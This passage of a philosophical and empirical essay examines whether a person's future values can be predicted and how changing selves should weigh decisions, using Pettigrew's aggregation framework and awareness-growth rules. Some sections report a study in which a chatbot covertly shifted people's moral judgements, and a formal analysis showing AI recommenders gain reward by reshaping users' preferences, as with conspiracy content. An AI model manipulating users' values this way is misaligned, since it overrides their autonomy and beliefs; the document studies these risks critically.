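where σ is the standard deviation of the final scores (also 0.82) and r is the correlation. So the model would get the average rise exactly right, but its typical error for one person would be almost twice the size of that rise.

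Some of this error comes from the questionnaire, because people do not answer the same items identically on different days. But that is unlikely to explain the police recruits' security scores. The average rose by a statistically insignificant 0.17, while the correlation between recruits' first and second scores was only 0.12, compared with 0.53 to 0.82 for the other nine values. Bardi and colleagues suggest that the job affects recruits in opposite ways, since officers protect public safety but risk their own. Security may have become more important to some recruits and less important to others. With 39 people the correlation is imprecise, but even a generous margin of error puts it no higher than about 0.4. A prediction of no change would have been fairly accurate for the group's average but inaccurate for many individual recruits.

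Many values are fairly stable, so a model that predicts no change for anyone will often get close to people's later scores without describing how values change. A useful model has to be more accurate than that, particularly for people whose values did change.

The average may be enough for group decisions. A city planning childcare needs to know how many parents will want to return to work, not which ones, whereas Ruth needs a prediction about herself.

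*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg et al., 2020) describes the best-known attempt to predict individual lives from survey data, a 2017 contest called the Fragile Families Challenge. In it, 160 teams received data on more than 4,000 American families, with nearly 13,000 variables covering the years from a child's birth to age nine. They had to predict six outcomes at age fifteen, including the child's grades, the child's "grit" (perseverance), and whether the family had been evicted.

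The teams scored their models by R², the fraction by which a model reduces squared error compared with guessing the average for everyone. The best models reached about 0.2 for school grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other outcomes. An R² of 0.2 means the typical error is only about 11% smaller than it would be from guessing the average. The best models did only slightly better than a simple statistical model with four variables that researchers had chosen in advance.

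Later work suggests that better algorithms would solve only part of the problem. In *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (2024), Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families and divided prediction error into two parts. Learning error arises because a model has too few examples to work out how the variables relate to the outcome. More data or a better algorithm can reduce it. Irreducible error remains even if the model uses the available variables perfectly, because families with identical records can have different outcomes. The difference may come from something that happened after the records ended, or from something the survey didn't ask about or measured badly.

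The challenge did not test predictions of values, so its scores don't directly show how well Ruth's values could be predicted. People's earlier values also predict their later ones better than a family's history predicted an eviction. But predictions about Ruth would have the same sources of irreducible error. Her baby's temperament and her next conductor's behaviour could affect what she comes to care about, and neither is in any data about her now.

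### Telling change from noise

The individual differences in these studies mix real change with inconsistent answers. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the two by asking people the same moral questions repeatedly. Participants chose which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in up to eight respects, such as the years of life they would gain, their number of dependants and how much they used to drink. The analysis covers 404 people who completed at least three of five possible sessions over up to two weeks, with 60 comparisons in each session.

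Six comparisons appeared twice in every session. Keswani and colleagues measured response stability as how often a person gave their most frequent answer to a repeated comparison. On average, people gave a different answer between 6% and 20% of the time, and more often when the choice was difficult for them.

To measure model stability, Keswani and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model to each person's answers in each session. They then compared the models' predictions for 10,000 randomly generated pairs of patients, correcting for chance agreement. If a person's models for two sessions make different predictions, the person may have changed how they decide.

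A participant can be stable on one measure and unstable on the other. Someone who finds many choices close may answer the repeated questions inconsistently while weighing the features in the same way throughout. When Keswani and colleagues split the participants at the median of each measure, 55 had unstable responses but stable models, and 49 had stable responses but unstable models. Another 147 were stable on both measures, and 153 were unstable on both.

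However, neither measure separates real change from random variation. Someone who sees a comparison ten times and picks patient A the first six times, then patient B the last four, has a response stability of 0.6, as does someone who picks A six times in random order. Fitted models may also differ between sessions only because 60 inconsistent answers are too few to estimate a person's weights precisely.

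The timing of sessions provides better evidence, and it suggests that some people's preferences did drift. Agreement between sessions fell slightly as the gap between them grew (a correlation of −0.12), whereas pure noise should leave agreement the same at any gap. Among the 153 people who were unstable on both measures, models trained on one session also became less accurate over later questions in three of four tests. Keswani and colleagues also report that the weights this group gave to the features shifted increasingly across sessions (a correlation of 0.74), but this figure is much less informative because their measure adds up all the shifts so far and so can never fall.

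Instability made people harder to predict. Neural networks trained on each person's own answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher, on average, for people unstable on both measures than for people stable on both. For a version of the language model GPT-2 trained on everyone's pooled answers, the difference was 5 points, but this model made more errors than the personal ones in all four stability groups. A record of a person's own choices gave better predictions than a larger record of other people's, and Ruth has no record of her choices as a mother.

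Keswani and colleagues also found that many of the more stable participants relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. They acknowledge that choices alone cannot show whether these participants were getting tired or had worked out what they cared about.

### An experiment that tried to change people's judgements

Researchers can't randomly assign people to have children, so studies of parents cannot fully rule out other causes of change. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested an influence that researchers can control. In Hong Kong, 53 people rated the immorality of eight acts from 1 to 9, such as a manager promoting a relative who did her job badly. After rating each act, they talked to a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the act again. For four of the acts, the chatbot discussed the act and tried to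 change the rating without saying so. For the other four, the controls, it chatted about a neutral topic, such as whether cats or dogs are better. Fourteen to sixteen days later, 47 of them rated all the acts again.

The chatbot argued for leniency if the first rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. (At exactly 5 it picked a direction at random.) These are the average ratings for each condition:

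| Condition | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Neutral conversation (the same 47) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |
| Chatbot argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |

Teng and colleagues report large effects, measured by Cohen's *d* (the difference between two averages divided by a standard deviation). For leniency, *d* was 0.83 just after the conversation and 1.05 at the follow-up. For strictness, it was 1.58 and then 2.27, although the abstract gives 2.07 as the largest effect. They describe the influence as growing over the two weeks, but the ratings at the two times did not differ significantly. Dividing the strictness changes by the pooled standard deviation of the ratings gives a *d* of about 0.95 both times.

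A more serious difficulty is that the chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway. Averaging all the control ratings hides this drift, because high first ratings drift down and low ones drift up. Teng and colleagues therefore also compared each set of ratings with control ratings that had started on the same side of the midpoint. Immediately after the conversation, only the ratings that the chatbot had argued about had moved, which is good evidence of a short-term effect.

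The evidence that the effect lasted is weaker. Between the second and third ratings, the high control ratings fell, while the ratings that the chatbot had already lowered stayed about the same. Teng and colleagues take this as a sign that the persuasion persisted, but it also means that the gap between the two sets of ratings narrowed. They don't report the most useful test, which would compare the total change over two weeks with the change in the matched controls.

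It is also unclear whether the conversations changed what participants cared about for its own sake. Participants may instead have come to think that the manager had a better excuse. Their views on how much punishment each person deserved did not consistently follow the chatbot's arguments, though Teng and colleagues regard punishment as a separate kind of judgement.

Individuals also varied widely. Teng and colleagues calculated how far each person's ratings moved in the direction the chatbot wanted, as a fraction of the first rating. Just after the conversations, the average was 0.087 and the standard deviation was 0.151. If these scores followed a bell curve, more than a quarter of the participants moved in the opposite direction. Some of that spread is noise, since ratings also varied after the neutral conversations. Even though the researchers chose the influence, its direction and its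 timing, the average shift would have been a poor predictor of any one participant's shift.

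## When values change, which of them should guide the decision?

Even if Ruth could accurately forecast her later values, she would still have to decide whether her present or later values should guide her choice. Suppose she knew that she now prefers a childless life in the orchestra but would prefer life with her child if she became a mother. Expected utility theory works from a single utility function, but Ruth has two that rank these lives in opposite orders.

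### A person as a group of selves

Pettigrew develops his answer through the case of Aneri, who can either train as a police officer or become a conservation officer for her local council. She values conformity slightly more than self-direction. The conservation job leaves some room for self-direction and would suit her as she is, while police work leaves very little and would frustrate her. But people tend to take on values that fit their jobs. If Aneri joins the police, she will probably come to value conformity more, and police work would then suit her very slightly better than conservation suits her now. (The police recruits in the last section showed no such shift on average, so this is a supposition about Aneri rather than a fact about the police.)

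Pettigrew rejects letting Aneri's present self always decide, because she could then outgrow her present values only if doing so served them. He also rejects judging each career only by the values she would have in it, because that would give her a reason to change her values whenever the new ones were easier to satisfy.

Pettigrew treats a person as a group of past, present and future selves, each with its own utilities. In a short 2021 summary, he says the present self has the power to decide for the group until the next self takes over. It therefore has something like a moral duty to consider the others, though it may give itself somewhat more weight.

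The Aggregate Utility Solution turns this into a formula. Let s be one full description of how things might turn out, including what the person values at each time. The group's utility for s is

U(s) = α₁u₁(s) + α₂u₂(s) + … + αₙuₙ(s),

where uᵢ(s) is how much the self at time i values that outcome and αᵢ is the weight on that self. No weight is negative, and together they sum to 1. The value of an option a is then

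V(a) = Σ P(s | a) U(s), summed over the possible outcomes s,

and the person should choose the option with the highest value. The probabilities P are her present ones. Pettigrew sees no need to average beliefs, because all her selves want their beliefs to be true, and her present beliefs should already take account of the evidence the others provide. Utilities have no such shared target, so a future self could reasonably complain if the present one used only its own.

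Here are some invented utilities for Aneri. In each row, "later Aneri" is the person she would become in that job.

| | Present Aneri | Later Aneri |
|---|---|---|
| Police work | 3 | 9 |
| Conservation | 8 | 8 |

If w is the weight on her present values, police work scores 3w + 9(1 − w) = 9 − 6w, and conservation scores 8 whatever w is. With equal weights, conservation wins by 8 to 6. If her present values get a weight of only 0.1, police work wins by 8.4 to 8. Police work wins only when w is below one sixth.

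The result also depends on how likely she thinks it is that police work would change her. If the chance is only 80%, and otherwise she would go on valuing it at 3, her later self's expected utility for police work is 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 3 = 7.8, and police work is the worse option at every weight.

The decision can also depend on whether past selves count. Suppose Aneri is again certain that her values would change soon after she joined the police. She has already lived ten adult years with her present values, would spend thirty in the police, and gives every adult year equal weight. Her present values then get a weight of 10/40 = 0.25, and conservation scores 8 against 7.5 for police work. If only future years count, the weight of her present values falls to almost nothing and police work scores higher.

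### Why average utilities?

Aneri could avoid numbers by asking each self to rank the options and combining the rankings, as voting systems do. Pettigrew objects that rankings leave out how much each self cares. He gives two groups of three voters choosing between a and b. In the first group, the voters value a at 10, 4 and 7, and b at 1, 5 and 3. In the second, they value a at 5, 1 and 6, and b at 4, 10 and 4. In both groups, two of the three voters prefer a, so any method that uses only rankings must treat the groups alike. But average utility favours a by 7 to 3 in the first group and b by 6 to 4 in the second.

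The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining rankings can meet three conditions at once: it preserves unanimous preferences, it has no dictator, and its ranking of two options depends only on how individuals rank those two. Pettigrew thinks the last condition is implausible for selves. The Borda count, which gives an option more points the higher each voter ranks it, violates this condition, since moving a third option can change the gap between the other two. Its usual drawback is that voters can gain by misreporting their rankings, but this hardly matters here because selves don't cast votes. However, the number of options ranked between a and b is only a rough guide to how much more someone values a, which utilities measure directly.

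Even with utilities, there is a choice about when to average them. Pettigrew illustrates this with Maura and Noni, who are deciding whether to see a film called *Washington*. It could be a biopic of the president or a political drama set in the city. Maura would value a biopic at 3 and a drama at −5, and thinks a biopic is 75% likely. Noni has the opposite tastes and the opposite beliefs. Each of them therefore expects a utility of

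0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × (−5) = 1

from going, compared with 0 for staying at home. Averaging these expected utilities tells them to go. But if they average their utilities for each kind of film first, they get −1 for the biopic and −1 for the drama, so they should stay at home. They both want to go, but for incompatible reasons.

Pettigrew prefers to average the underlying utilities, because he doesn't want to preserve merely superficial agreement. But the advice can then depend on how finely someone describes the outcomes, an instability he credits to Hild. Maura and Noni should go if they list only "seeing *Washington*", but not if they list the two kinds of film.

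Pettigrew's own rule has this problem too. In one example he is deciding whether to adopt a girl called Sophie, and at every time he values adopting her at 2 and not adopting her at 1. He then splits adoption into two outcomes, one where Sophie turns out to be an introvert and one where she is an extrovert. His utilities for these change over the years as he learns more about her. If he weights his selves equally, adoption now has a value of 0, so he should not adopt. Pettigrew believes he can solve this problem. But until someone settles how much detail to include, adding detail to a model of Ruth could reverse the resulting decision even if every forecast stayed the same.

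Pettigrew gives what he calls a dominance argument for making the group's utilities a weighted average of the selves' utilities, rather than, say, the highest number that any self gives. If a set of group utilities is not a weighted average, some weighted average is closer to every self's utilities. In an invented example, Ruth the violinist values an orchestral life at 8 and a life with a child at 2, while Ruth the mother has these the other way round. Taking the higher number each time gives 8 and 8, which is a squared distance of 36 from each self's utilities. The average gives 5 and 5, which reduces that distance to 9 + 9 = 18 for both.

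This is a good reason to average for anyone who thinks the group's utilities should stay as close as possible to those of its members, but it doesn't support any particular weights. An average ignores how evenly the selves fare. With equal weights, a life that one self values at 10 and another at 0 scores the same as one that both value at 5. Someone who thinks no self should have to live a life she hates would want a different rule.

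### Putting two selves on one scale

The averages are meaningful only if a 6 for one self represents as much value as a 6 for another, and the usual way of measuring utilities does not guarantee this. Suppose we double all the utilities Aneri would have as a police officer. The new numbers represent her preferences equally well, because she still ranks every option and every gamble the same way. But police work now has a utility of 18 for her, and with equal weights it beats conservation by 10.5 to 8. Adding 10 to all her utilities would also favour police work, because this self exists only if Aneri joins the police, so only the average for police work would rise.

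One simple remedy, which Pettigrew discusses as the zero-one rule, sets each self's worst outcome at 0 and best at 1. But this gives a self who hardly cares which outcome occurs the same range as one who cares intensely. Another remedy uses fixed points, outcomes that a person values equally at both times. Say Aneri is confident that a week of flu and a week's holiday will always matter to her as much as they do now. If her present scale puts them at 1 and 4 and her later scale at 2 and 8, she should halve the later numbers, which turns the 18 back into a 9.

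Pettigrew argues that comparisons between selves are possible. Fixed points, which are things whose value to a person stays the same, make this plausible for many changes of value, but they are harder to find for parenthood. A holiday may mean something different to Ruth once she has a child, and her choices alone could not show that its value to her had stayed the same.

Randell's objection to measuring utilities with gambles also applies to Pettigrew, who obtains his numbers that way. The method assumes that a chance has value only because of what it might bring, so a rational person should be indifferent between a sure thing and a gamble with the same expected utility. Randell, following the philosophers Stefánsson and Bradley, rejects this assumption. People can enjoy winning a lottery even when the prize is worth less than the ticket, partly because winning was so unlikely. If risk has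 a value of its own, someone's attitude to a gamble reflects both the prize and the risk, and the method cannot separate them.

Risk can also be part of the experience, as in mountaineering. Randell's new teacher, surrounded by jaded colleagues, may be proud that she still cares about her pupils. If she had been guaranteed beforehand to go on caring, she would have no reason for that pride.

Pettigrew concedes that willingness to take risks does not always match strength of desire, but thinks it usually matches well enough. Randell replies that transformative experiences are unusual cases. The objection is convincing for mountaineering and perhaps for police work, but it is less clear that parents value parenthood partly for its risks. The objection also applies to only one way of obtaining utilities, so Aneri could still average numbers from another source, such as judgements about whether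 one improvement in her life matters more than another.

### Who sets the weights?

The weights can determine the decision, but Pettigrew's rule requires only that they be non-negative and sum to 1. Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, argues that this limits the rule's practical use. In her example, Fernando's pension scheme offers to give 10% of his pension to effective charities once he retires. He would like this now, but he knows that when he retires he will prefer to spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets. If he accepts, he can never withdraw. Pettigrew thinks he should accept, but the rule supports that only if Fernando gives his present self enough weight.

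Pettigrew does offer reasons for choosing some weights over others. Drawing on the philosopher Derek Parfit, he suggests giving more weight to selves who are psychologically closer to the present one, such as those that share more of its memories and values. He also thinks people should give weight to past selves whose sacrifices they now benefit from. If Aneri's younger self gave up her evenings to study ecology, that could count in favour of conservation.

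Burri answers with the example of Fernanda, whose values change in the opposite direction. She now wants the portraits but would prefer to give to charity once she retires. By the argument from psychological closeness, she should commit the money to portraits. Burri thinks Fernanda could reasonably give her later values more weight because they are morally better. Pettigrew's rule allows this, but the decision then rests on a moral judgement that the formula only expresses. Burri still recommends the book, because she doubts that any work in decision theory could do much better.

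Weights that favour nearby selves also shift as time passes. Fernando might pay a fee today to commit his pension to charity and, if he could, another fee at 70 to get it back, leaving him where he began but poorer. The philosopher Arif Ahmed raised a similar objection to Parfit. Pettigrew replies that being exploitable in this way does not make a person irrational. Even if he is right, Fernando would follow the same rule at both ages and reach opposite decisions.

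### When an adviser can change the person

So far each person has been choosing for herself. The problem gets harder when someone else chooses and can influence what she will value. Carroll, who led the 2022 work on recommender systems, studied this problem with four colleagues in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They extended the Markov decision process, a standard model in which a system repeatedly chooses actions and receives rewards. In the standard version, the rewards for an action never depend on whose values do the scoring. A Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, or DR-MDP, has five elements:

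- **S** is the set of possible states of the world.
- **Θ** is the set of possible "cognitive states" of the person, covering anything that affects her evaluations, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions.
- **A** is the set of actions the system can take.
- **T** gives the probability of each next state of the world and of the person, given the present ones and the system's action.
- **R_θ** is a family of reward functions, one for each cognitive state θ. Each scores every possible event, including events that happen while the person is in a different cognitive state.

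In their main example, an AI system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob begins in a natural state, in which he scores the system's inaction at 10 and seeing conspiracy theories at −100. Seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores them at +100 and inaction at −100. If the system then does nothing, he returns to his natural state. In each state, Bob also applies his current scores to the other state, so natural Bob would not want to see conspiracy theories even if he came to believe them, and conspiracy-minded Bob would want to see them even if he stopped believing them.

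To choose a policy, the designer must decide which Bob does the scoring. Three rounds are enough to show how much this matters.

| Which preferences do the scoring | Do nothing three times | Show conspiracies three times |
|---|---|---|
| Those Bob has in each round | 30 | 100 |
| Those he had at the start | 30 | −300 |
| Those he has at the end | 30 | 300 |

The first row shows the real-time objective. Bob dislikes the first round, but by the third his new enthusiasm has more than made up for it. The paper proves a general version of this result for a simple class of cases in which a person can change only once. If the changed person could do better on average over the long run than the unchanged one, a system that plans far enough ahead will always have an incentive to change her. Under this objective, the best life for Ruth would be whichever one produced the Ruth who was easiest to satisfy.

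Scoring everything by the initial preferences protects natural Bob, but only because he started out that way. If he had started as a conspiracy theorist, the system would keep showing him conspiracies, and if he lost interest, it would convert him back. Scoring by initial preferences can also push people away from those preferences. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. A system that served his initial ambition would make him a poet and keep him one, even though he would then score every period of his life at −10.

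Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives in all.

| Objective | Which preferences do the scoring | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the person has at each moment | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | Those she has at the end | Ignores what every earlier self thought of the influence |
| Initial reward | Those she has at the start | Can lock her into them |
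| Natural shifts reward | Those she would have developed if the system had done nothing | Gives up on improving that development, and can still cause unwanted influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those she has at each moment, but the system must not alter how they develop | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic reward | Those she has now, looking one step ahead | Limits what the system can do, and can still reward clickbait |
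| Privileged reward | One set that the designer considers correct | Someone has to decide which set is correct |
| ParetoUD | All the sets she could come to have, none of which may rate the result below inaction | Often permits only inaction |

The 2022 estimator used a version of natural shifts, and Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition is a case of privileged reward. ParetoUD is the most cautious of the eight. It lets the system influence someone only if every self she could become rates the system's behaviour at least as highly as doing nothing. Among the policies that pass this test, it picks one that can't be improved for one self without making things worse for another. In Bob's case only inaction passes, because his natural self objects to any conspiracy content.

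Each objective either permits undesirable influence or is too risk-averse to be useful. The examples are deliberately simple, but one failure is enough to show that an objective is not safe in general. A ninth objective might do better. ParetoUD also has a problem with decisions like Ruth's, because it treats doing nothing as neutral. If an adviser does nothing and Ruth keeps putting off the decision, she will eventually be too old to have a child.

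### The same numbers with a different story

Most people would say the system should leave Bob alone. The paper then changes the story but keeps every number the same. Diana is tired and scrolling through her phone on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out. While tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once she has exercised and has more energy, she scores being left alone at −100 and a nudge at +100, even for times when she will be tired. Many people would now approve of the influence, though some would find it paternalistic.

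Diana's case is mathematically identical to Bob's, so any objective that uses only the mathematics must treat them alike. If Diana's trainer should nudge her but Bob's system should leave him alone, no such objective can get both cases right.

This result also holds for Pettigrew's averages. Three rounds of influence are worth −300 by the original self's values and 300 by the changed self's. If the original self has weight w, influence has a value of −300w + 300(1 − w) = 300 − 600w, compared with 30 for doing nothing. Influence therefore has the higher value whenever w is below 0.45, for both Bob and Diana. Protecting Bob while nudging Diana requires giving them different weights, and the reason for doing so has to come from the story. The same difficulty arises with Fernando and Fernanda.

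One could object that the model leaves out whether a person's beliefs are true. Bob comes to believe falsehoods and Diana doesn't, so a better model would include a variable for this. Carroll and colleagues accept that their description is incomplete, but think it would be very hard in practice to include everything morally relevant. Their argument therefore shows that a person's preferences and the rule by which they change are not enough to tell the two cases apart, but it doesn't show that no formal model could.

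### Rules for how people may be changed

Some work from 2026 tries to supply the missing information. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose that an AI system should improve people's well-being only in ways that meet five constraints on how it changes them. They call these constraints meta-preferences:

- **Inner coherence** limits conflict between a person's short-term wants, practical goals, identity and deeper values.
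- **Reflective endorsement** limits how much she would object, at the end, to the path she had taken.
- **Bounded influence** limits how far and how fast the system may shift her preferences, compared with how they would have developed under some baseline.
- **Epistemic integrity** forbids the system to increase the factual errors that her preferences depend on.
- **Empowerment under uncertainty** favours keeping her options open when the system is unsure what she wants.

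Epistemic integrity could distinguish Bob from Diana, because conspiracy theories give him false beliefs and exercise does not give her any. This improves on the eight objectives, which have no variable for false beliefs.

The other constraints help less with a transformative choice. If parenthood changes people as much as Paul thinks, a tight limit on influence would stop an adviser from encouraging Ruth to have a child, even if she would be right to have one. A loose limit might allow Bob's conversion. Keeping her options open is also difficult, since having a child and waiting too long each rule out different lives.

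Reflective endorsement relies on people's approval after their values change. *Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew 2022) shows that this is a poor test. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein had proposed that a government may nudge people towards a choice if they would judge themselves better off afterwards. Paul and Sunstein later pointed out that this test goes wrong when the nudge changes what people value. Pettigrew imagines a government nudging him to adopt a child when he would rather remain childless. He bonds with the child and is glad of the nudge, so it passes the test, but the government had no right to change his goals this way.

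His case of Deborah is starker. If she conceives now, while she has a virus, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. Waiting three months would avoid that risk. Whichever child she has, she will love that child and be glad not to have had a different one, but her later gladness is a bad reason to conceive now.

Kanwal and Tran's five constraints might together rule out some of these cases, but the paper leaves others to choose the limits, the baseline and the ways of measuring change. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that their constraints are not the only correct ones, and that limiting change is the wrong aim when someone's existing preferences come from addiction or discrimination. Their criticism that inaction always satisfies ParetoUD isn't quite right. Inaction trivially meets the requirement that no self be worse off than under inaction, but it fails ParetoUD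 when another policy would be better for some selves and worse for none.

People's preferences about how they change could also guide the decision. Pettigrew describes Giang, who values seriousness in everything but wishes he valued it slightly less and frivolity slightly more. His friend Gail has the balance he wants, and he expects to become more like her if he spends more time with her. His wish is a good reason to do so. But such wishes can change along with a person's other values. Natural Bob doesn't want to become a conspiracy theorist, and conspiracy-minded Bob doesn't want to stop being one, so their preferences about how to change also conflict.

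Freezing people's present values is no solution either. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) models people whose AI assistants learn their values, then pull them back towards their old ones. Suppose a person's values start at 0, her circumstances now favour 1, and she closes a tenth of the remaining gap each month. After two months she reaches 0.19. If an assistant also pulls her back each month by two fifths of the distance between her values at the start of that month and its record of them, which is still at 0, she reaches only 0.15. In the full model, which adds social influence and sudden shocks, strong and inflexible assistants can lock people into outdated values.

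The model assumes, however, that certain values best fit a person's circumstances, and it measures success by how close she gets to them. Tomašev and colleagues state that this is not an ethical claim. An assistant that kept recommending concert tours to Ruth after the birth might be holding her back or helping her keep something precious. Which of these is true depends on the values she ought to have, and the model takes those as an input.

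### What a perfect simulation would leave open

A perfect simulation of Ruth would leave the same problem of choosing which of her values should guide the decision. Carroll and colleagues assume that the designer already knows every set of preferences a person could come to have and how each one leads to the next. Their eight objectives still fail, even though a perfect simulation could reveal no more than this about her preferences.

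Simulating Ruth would still improve the formula's inputs. It could show how strongly she would come to care about a child, how likely that was, and perhaps whether the change came from false beliefs. But if the simulated mother said that her child mattered more than the orchestra, the real Ruth would still have to decide how much that should count against her present view. If she let the simulated mother set the weights, she would just be handing the decision to her changed self.

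Pettigrew's case of Cheragh shows that even perfectly accurate reports from later selves can do little to settle a decision. Cheragh is deciding whether to write a novel. Writing it would raise her literary standards so much that the book no longer met them, and she would regret writing it. If she didn't write it, her standards would stay the same, and she would regret not having written a novel that met them. If she simulated both futures, she would find sincere regret in each.

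Cheragh could still get an answer from the weighted average, because one regret may be stronger than the other, but she would have to choose the weights herself. She might not need exact weights. Aneri, for example, only has to judge whether her present values deserve more than a sixth of the total weight. She would have to make that judgment whether the 3 and the 9 came from a simple model or from a simulation of her whole career.

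## Can a model include values the person cannot yet conceive?

Aneri can weigh her present values against her later ones because she already understands both. She values conformity and self-direction now, and joining the police would only change how much each matters to her. Parenthood might give Ruth something to care about that she has no concept of today. Such a value is hard to represent in an explicit model because the model's builder has to decide beforehand what a person can value. Dietrich and List start from a set of properties, the recommender models start from a vector with one number for each feature, and a DR-MDP starts from a set of possible reward functions.

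### What a fixed list leaves out

Suppose a modeller describes Ruth's possible lives with two yes-or-no properties, good music and a secure income. That makes four combinations, which Ruth ranks as

{music, security} > {music} > {security} > ∅.

A third property doubles the number of combinations to eight. The old ranking still orders the four without the new property, but it doesn't rank the four that include it. Leaving out ties, 8!/4! = 1,680 rankings of all eight keep the old four in order.

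Extra assumptions reduce that number. Dietrich and List describe a stricter version of their model in which the weighing relation is separable, meaning that the properties two alternatives share don't affect which ranks higher. If Ruth's ranking is separable and the new property always makes a life better, only six rankings remain. In one, the new property outweighs music and security together, while in another it only breaks ties between lives that match on the other two. Ruth's present preferences fit both equally well, so they don't indicate whether she would give up the orchestra for the new property.

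A model that omits the property predicts that Ruth will choose as if the property had no weight. This is a different problem from working out which reasons will become salient. When Ruth was choosing between the touring post and the local one, the modeller had already listed time with a child and only had to work out whether it counted yet.

### Parenthood as awareness growth

Decision theorists use the term awareness growth for coming to consider a possibility or property that one previously had no concept of. Some also include familiar possibilities that a person failed to think of. Steele and Stefánsson (2022) argue in *Transformative experience, awareness growth and the limits of rational planning* that awareness growth is the best way to understand Paul's cases. A new parent may discover a kind of tiredness that still lets her function reasonably well. They call this expansion, because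 it adds a new level to something she already knew about. She may also realise that her child's sociability affects how much she enjoys other people's company. They call this refinement, because it adds a new variable.

Steele and Stefánsson reach this view by elimination. Someone who doesn't know which of several possible experiences she will have faces the ordinary uncertainty that decision theory was built for. Someone who can't give those experiences precise probabilities is in a more unusual position, but they think it is still not unusual enough to match what Paul describes. The remaining case is someone who doesn't know what the possible experiences are.

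Steele and Stefánsson's account fits Mary less well. In her black-and-white room, she can already list "seeing red" as a possible experience, but she seems to lack acquaintance with it. They could reply that her description is too coarse, and that leaving the room lets her divide it into experiences she could not tell apart before.

Pettigrew's fine-graining response avoids part of the problem. The description "I become a parent and value it at 10" covers every reason Ruth might have for valuing it at 10, including reasons she can't conceive of yet. But the number isn't linked to any particular feature of her life as a mother, so it wouldn't help her choose between touring and a local post.

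### How beliefs change after a discovery

Most formal work on awareness growth concerns probabilities. Bayes's rule doesn't cover discoveries, because a newly discovered possibility had no earlier probability to revise. The economists Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, proposed a rule for this situation. If A and B are mutually exclusive possibilities that a person already considered, P is her old probability and P⁺ her new one, then

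P⁺(A) / P⁺(B) = P(A) / P(B).

Suppose Ruth thinks that if she has a child, there is a 50% chance she will go on touring, a 30% chance she will take a local post and a 20% chance she will stop playing. Then a colleague mentions that two violinists could share one post, which had never occurred to her, and she gives this a 20% chance. The rule divides the remaining 80% among the other three possibilities in their original ratio of 5 : 3 : 2, so their chances become 40%, 24% and 16%. If she later rules out job-sharing, ordinary Bayesian updating will take her back to the original figures.

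Karni and Vierø count new consequences and new acts as expansions of a person's universe. They treat discovering a link between a known act and a known consequence separately, because it only makes possible something the person had ruled out. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) later generalised the theory so that a discovery can also rule out something the person had considered possible.

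The philosopher Richard Bradley's 2017 version uses conditional probabilities. If we assume that one of the old possibilities is true, each should be as likely as it was before the discovery. This gives the same answer as the ratio rule for Ruth's job-share, but the two can differ when a new possibility overlaps with the old ones.

Steele and Stefánsson give an example of such an overlap. A man sees his partner enter his best friend's house on an evening when she was supposed to be working. Say he thinks there is a 60% chance they are having an affair and a 40% chance they are just good friends. Someone then suggests that the two may be planning a surprise party for him. If he gives this a 50% chance, and thinks it would mean they are just friends, the chance of an affair falls to 30% and the chance of friendship rises to 70%. The ratio of the two has changed from 3:2 to 3:7, which is not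 irrational. Bradley's rule allows the change because, if there is no party, the chances are still 60% and 40%.

An example from the philosopher Anna Mahtani also challenges Bradley's rule. Someone believes that every ten-pence coin has a lion on its tails side, so before a toss she gives heads and the lion a 50% chance each. She then realises that some coins show Stonehenge instead, and guesses that one in ten do, so the lion's chance falls to 45%. If the coin shows either heads or a lion, the only possibilities she had originally considered, the lion's chance is now 0.45/0.95, or about 47%, rather than the 50% that Bradley's rule requires.

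Steele and Stefánsson conclude that there is probably no general rule for revising beliefs when awareness grows. The old ratios stay the same when the discovery isn't evidence for either of the two possibilities over the other, but that is true almost by definition. One could defend the rules by splitting each example into two steps, in which the person first becomes aware of the new possibility and then learns something from it, but Steele and Stefánsson find the second step artificial, since nothing further happens that she could learn from. Splitting the examples also wouldn't help a modeller, who would still have to know what Ruth will discover and what she will take it as evidence for in order to predict her later beliefs.

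### What a discovery is worth

These rules also leave the utilities almost unchanged. Karni and Vierø link a person's preferences before and after a discovery with an axiom called invariant risk preferences, which keeps her ranking of lotteries the same whatever acts she is considering. A sure outcome counts as a lottery, so after any discovery Ruth must still rank keeping her post without a child above having a child and losing the post. If she becomes a mother and would now give up the post to have her child, she has reversed that ranking, which the axiom does not allow.

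Reverse Bayesianism describes someone who discovers new possibilities but feels the same about the old ones. That is reasonable for a theory of belief, but in Paul's cases the person's feelings about the old possibilities change. An economist could keep the axiom by claiming that "having a child and no post" becomes a new outcome once Ruth knows what having a child is like. Her old preferences would then not constrain how she ranks it.

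A person may also expect to discover something without knowing what it is. Karni and Vierø (2014), in *Awareness of Unawareness*, represent this with an extra consequence, x, which means "none of the above". In their example, each of two medicines can succeed or fail. A state of the world specifies what each medicine would do, so there are 2² = 4 states. Adding x for unforeseen side effects raises the number to 3² = 9, and in five of these at least one medicine has an effect that nobody can yet describe.

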